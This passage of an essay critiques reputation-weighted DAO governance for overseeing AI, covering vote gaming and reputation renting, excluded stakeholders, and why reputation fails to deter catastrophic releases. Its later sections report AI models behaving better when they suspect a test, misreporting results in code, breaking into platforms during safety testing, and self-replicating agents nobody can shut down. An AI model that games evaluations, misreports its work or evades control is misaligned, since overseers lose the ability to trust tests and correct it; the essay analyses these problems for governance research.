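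Even without a faction, members gain by ending up on the winning side, whether or not that side is right. A reviewer who finds an AI audit sloppy but expects the others to approve it would lose reputation by staking against it, so her safest course is to approve it or say nothing. Kaal wants these judgments to serve as feedback on the work, but they are poor feedback if members mainly guess what others will do.

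### Faking, buying and renting reputation

Weidener et al. name Kaal and object that reputation voting creates new opportunities for reputation inflation and gaming. They make the point briefly in a review of how DAOs influence one another, citing Kaal's own paper. The specification shows how such gaming could work.

Fake identities do less direct damage here than in a system with one vote per person, because 260 units spread over fifty accounts are still 260 units. But they would defeat a cap on any one member's votes, such as the 5 percent cap that Tse suggests for tokens. A rich member with enough allies could also use them to gain reputation. Members cannot buy reputation from one another, but the program issues it in proportion to the fee, so the member could pay a second account for sham work and have the allies approve it. If the group held 26 percent of the reputation, it would also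 get 26 percent of the fee back.

One defense is to check that every account belongs to a different person. In the newsletter essay *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, sphelps describes several such schemes and warns that any reputation system is vulnerable if people can create unlimited AI agents. However, identity checks would not stop real people from colluding, and they are hard to reconcile with Kaal's earlier interest in reputation for anonymous systems.

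A ban on transfers does not stop private sales either. Whoever has the secret key to an account controls its reputation, and the owner can sell the key where no blockchain records the deal. Renting is even easier, because the specification lets a member authorize another account to stake reputation on their behalf. This helps members who are on vacation, but it also helps anyone trying to assemble a majority. In *DAO Decentralization* (2023), Austgen and colleagues built working prototypes of a "Dark DAO", which can bribe voters on a large scale while keeping the arrangement confidential. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) treats votes that people can verify but cannot coerce as a research priority. Bribery threatens ordinary elections too, but a public record of stakes lets the buyer easily check what the seller did, which a secret ballot makes hard.

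Early members have an advantage even when everybody behaves honestly, because they judge newcomers' work and receive a share of every later fee. In the specification, only a validation pool can change a member's balance, so reputation from the first year does not fade. The advantage would shrink if reputation expired gradually. It would also shrink if members earned reputation separately in each domain, as on the platform Colony, so that a good programmer had no extra say on medical ethics.

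The best real-world test of reputation-weighted voting is probably DAOstack, a platform that used it to evaluate proposals and allocate money. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* reports that the platform mainly hosted small, short-lived DAOs, and that its governance model worked but its economic incentives did not. In interviews, six core users raised power imbalances from both tokens and reputation. Six users of one failed platform are too few to be conclusive, but their accounts suggest that replacing tokens with reputation does not remove unequal power.

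### People without a vote

The specification describes a DAO as a group of experts who serve customers. This model is reasonable for a firm of auditors, but many of the people an AI system affects are neither experts nor customers. Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants, and a DAO of developers and auditors certifies the software. A rejected applicant has no reputation and therefore no vote. To earn reputation, she would have to do work that the existing members approve.

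Gandorfer and Micheler discuss Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. One of her principles for lasting arrangements is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Gandorfer and Micheler do not apply this principle to Kaal, but a DAO whose members all earned their votes fairly could still fail it if many people affected by its rules have no vote. Weidener et al. add that layered designs such as Kaal's "DAO of DAOs" can narrow participation further, because decisions pass through designated coordinators and fixed channels between the units.

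Membership can also be risky. Weidener et al. note that courts have held active participants in DAOs without a legal entity personally liable as partners. An applicant who joined to have her say might therefore share responsibility for the software that rejected her. A legal entity can protect members, but then a few named representatives must answer for everyone's decisions, a role few people would volunteer for.

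ETHOS would give users a place in its DAO, which is an improvement, but they would have little influence if developers and auditors held most of the votes. A right of appeal to someone outside the DAO, such as a court or a public regulator, would be a more reliable protection because that body would not depend on the DAO's members for its reputation. Kaal does not appear to have published a reply to Tse, to Gandorfer and Micheler or to Weidener et al., or to have explained how people without reputation could challenge a decision about AI.

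## Could a reputation system prevent an AI catastrophe?

A court or regulator could still help the rejected job applicant, because the employer can reconsider her and pay her for what she lost. Nobody can do that for the victims of a pandemic that someone engineered with an AI model's help. Such a pandemic is a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm so large or irreversible that later correction or compensation cannot remedy it. A reputation system would have to prevent such harm, but reputation mostly works by punishing people afterwards.

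### Why reputation deters a phone seller

Suppose a woman sells used phones online. If she ships a broken one, the buyer notices, knows who sent it and leaves a bad review. She wants to keep selling, and she would lose more from missed sales than she would make on one bad phone. Reputation deters her because people can observe her conduct and trace the harm to her, she expects to deal with them again, and the penalty is larger than the gain.

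Outsiders can rarely observe how carefully an AI company tested a model, so they judge it largely by what happens after release. But a developer who made ten releases, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster, would have about a 90 percent chance of a spotless record, and a DAO might give that developer a better reputation than a slower, more careful rival.

Tracing harm can also take a long time. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026. Independent researchers had only recently discovered who was behind the attack when the paper was written in November. They could at least trace it to one large company. If a criminal retrains a free model and attacks a hospital with it, investigators may never learn which model was used, and the original developer could reasonably say that the criminal deserves most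 of the blame.

Repeated dealings give a developer a reason to protect its reputation, but that reason is weak for a start-up that is about to run out of money or for founders who expect one release to make them rich. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no functioning community to lower the developer's score.

### A $5 million gain and a $100 billion risk

The size of the penalty is the hardest of these problems to fix. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by releasing a system with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a disaster would wipe out the developer's reputation, which is worth $50 million.

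| | Amount | Chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain | $5 million | Certain | $5 million |
| Developer's loss of reputation | $50 million | 1% | $0.5 million |
| Harm to society | $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion |

On average, the developer comes out $4.5 million ahead by releasing the system, although the expected harm is 200 times the gain. The developer's reputation would have to be worth more than $500 million to deter this release on its own, and even more to deter a more profitable one.

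The figures are invented, but the problem is general, because a developer can't lose more reputation than it has, however much harm it does. Lawsuits have a similar limit. A company with $2 billion in assets cannot pay $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit adds at most $20 million to its expected costs. That would deter this release but not one that earns $30 million. The example leaves out conscience and the fear of prison, which also restrain people.

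A reviewer who approves a dangerous model can also collect her reward long before the model hurts anyone, because a validation pool may close within days while the danger may take a year to appear. No critic seems to have raised this objection against Kaal by name, and he does not seem to have answered it.

### Review before release

A better design would penalize the developer for creating the risk, before any harm occurs. Suppose reviewers examine the system before release, and the developer loses its whole $50 million reputation if they find the danger. Even a 10 percent chance of detection then means an expected loss of $5 million, which cancels the gain. If the reviewers can also block the release, the developer has no gain to weigh against the penalty. This design would work well against the problem calculated above, provided that reviewers can detect the danger and somebody can withhold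 the system.

Kaal does not appear to have proposed using a reputation system to prevent an AI catastrophe. Validation pools judge finished work, so somebody could adapt them to review unreleased models, but that would extend his idea. Chaffer and colleagues' ETHOS could freeze an agent's deployment, but it relies heavily on performance logs and user feedback, most of which would exist only once people were using the agent.

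Outsiders already examine some models before release, without a blockchain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too few and too easy for METR (2026) to put an upper limit on what the model could do. Based on the results, past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

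For the later Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement. It had access to the model through the same kind of interface that customers' software uses, along with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary, but METR approved the final text. For its broader view, METR refers readers to a later assessment, for which it had much more internal information. A DAO's reviewers would also need that sort of access to internal information, and a company has good reasons not to give confidential or dangerous details to a large, partly anonymous membership.

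They would also need time, and some testers say they are getting far less of it before each release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The same article describes how OpenAI's models broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. So a rule that applies only at release can come too late, because a sufficiently capable model may do damage during testing.

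### Models that suspect a test

Even with enough time and access, reviewers may not see how a model normally behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release and studies how easily people or monitoring software can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some have weakened faster than the researchers anticipated.

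In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model reliably does what people intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives this figure.

This matters because a reputation score records observed behavior. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its score mostly describes its behavior in tests. More tests of the same kind would then make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Adding reviewers would not help much either, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most voters share.

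The 96 percent figure does not show that the model changed its behavior, because a model can suspect a test and carry on as usual. Some evidence suggests that recent models do change. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line made little difference for the older Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

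In the same post, peralice describes how an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs on other tasks as cheating. At first peralice thought the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code. A DAO member who skimmed the same transcripts for a small fee could easily have approved the runs.

Anthropic's internal audits also suggest that test awareness affects behavior. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company judged that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

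Better tests can help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in a simulated AI lab as research assistants. The simulation was realistic enough that the models could not reliably tell it from real use. AISI's later result makes it doubtful that this would still work on Mythos 5.2. Reviewers could also score a model on its record in real use, which would be sensible for a customer service tool. But if a model might cause a catastrophe, reviewers are supposed to hold it back from real use until they know it is safe.

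### Can anybody withhold the system?

Hu and Rong, who do not name Kaal, explain why it may not be enough for reviewers to find the danger. To govern by telling somebody what to do, people must be able to identify that person, claim authority over them and detect violations. Hu and Rong add that the person's obedience must change what the system does. Decentralized AI can leave nobody to identify (the accountability gap) or nobody able to stop the system (the incapacitation gap).

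Their most extreme example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and pay for their own computing. An agent creates a new agent when its token's market value passes a threshold, and the experiment had reached five generations. The people who launched the experiment cannot inspect the agents' processes, seize their money or shut them down. Lowering such an agent's reputation might drive away some customers, but it would not shut the agent down.

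Most powerful models are easier to control than that. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 quickly because they ran on servers it controlled. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and modify them and nobody can recall them. Reviewers therefore have a real chance to withhold a model only before its weights are public. Hu and Rong note that developers who cannot match the leading labs' computing budgets have a commercial reason to publish their models' weights.

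Hu and Rong somewhat overstate how powerless the law is. They use Tornado Cash to argue that punishing people does not affect running code, but they also cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the money passing through it because intermediaries complied. That is a large part of what a government wants when it fights money laundering. A similar drop in use would be much less reassuring for a model that can help design a pathogen, because one remaining user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

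A blockchain vote is also hard to enforce. If 90 percent of a DAO votes to withhold a model stored on a company's servers, the smart contract can record the result and block any payment it holds, but it does not control the servers, so the company can still release the model. The company could lose any money it had deposited with the contract, but someone would first have to make it pay a deposit.

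The DAO may not know which model the company is running. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey whose executive summary does not mention Kaal, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note that organizations are sometimes suspected of running a different program from the one they claim. Special hardware or cryptographic proofs can certify that a particular program produced a particular output, so a DAO could use them to check that the model answering customers is the one it approved. It still could not stop the company from running another model elsewhere. Oracles like those in ETHOS can confirm a report's source but not its truth. Allen and colleagues add that mainstream AI has not really adopted decentralized governance yet.

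### Building the limits into the protocol

Hu and Rong propose making forbidden actions fail instead of punishing them later. They compare this to a median barrier on a highway, which works whether or not the driver knows the traffic laws. Two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain illustrate the idea. Under ERC-8004, an agent has to register before it can build a reputation or appear to potential customers. ERC-8183 withholds payment until an evaluator has confirmed the work, and it can block funding for a job if the agent's reputation is below a set level.

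This partly supports Kaal. Reputation here is a condition of entry, so nobody has to find and punish the person behind the agent. It could exclude many careless or fraudulent agents from a market. But the rules bind only agents that use the protocol, and an agent can move to a blockchain with looser rules. Hu and Rong consider this more manageable than tracking down anonymous operators, because relatively few people build the underlying hardware and software. Even so, someone who uses a stolen model on a private computer to plan an attack does not need Ethereum or a good reputation on it.

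Protocol rules also give their writers great power, so Hu and Rong require legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. They doubt that DAOs can supply democratic legitimacy while wealthy token holders dominate and few members vote. Contestability could come from upgrades, expiry dates or the option to split off a new version. Transparency requires open code and a readable account of the values and tradeoffs in the protocol. Non-domination applies to large token holders, the protocol's designers and the operators of the network's computers.

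Kaal's reputation voting might reduce the influence of wealth, which would help with legitimacy and non-domination, but early members and organized factions could still dominate. Contestability is a particular problem for catastrophic risk. If a simple vote can lift a block on a dangerous model, a faction that wants the release needs to win only once, but if no vote can lift it, a mistaken block could keep a useful medical system from patients indefinitely. A delay and a second review by an independent body would reduce both dangers, though that body would need the same access and ability to recognize when a model's test behavior is misleading. Hu and Rong conclude that no existing proposal, including DAO governance, satisfies all four conditions.
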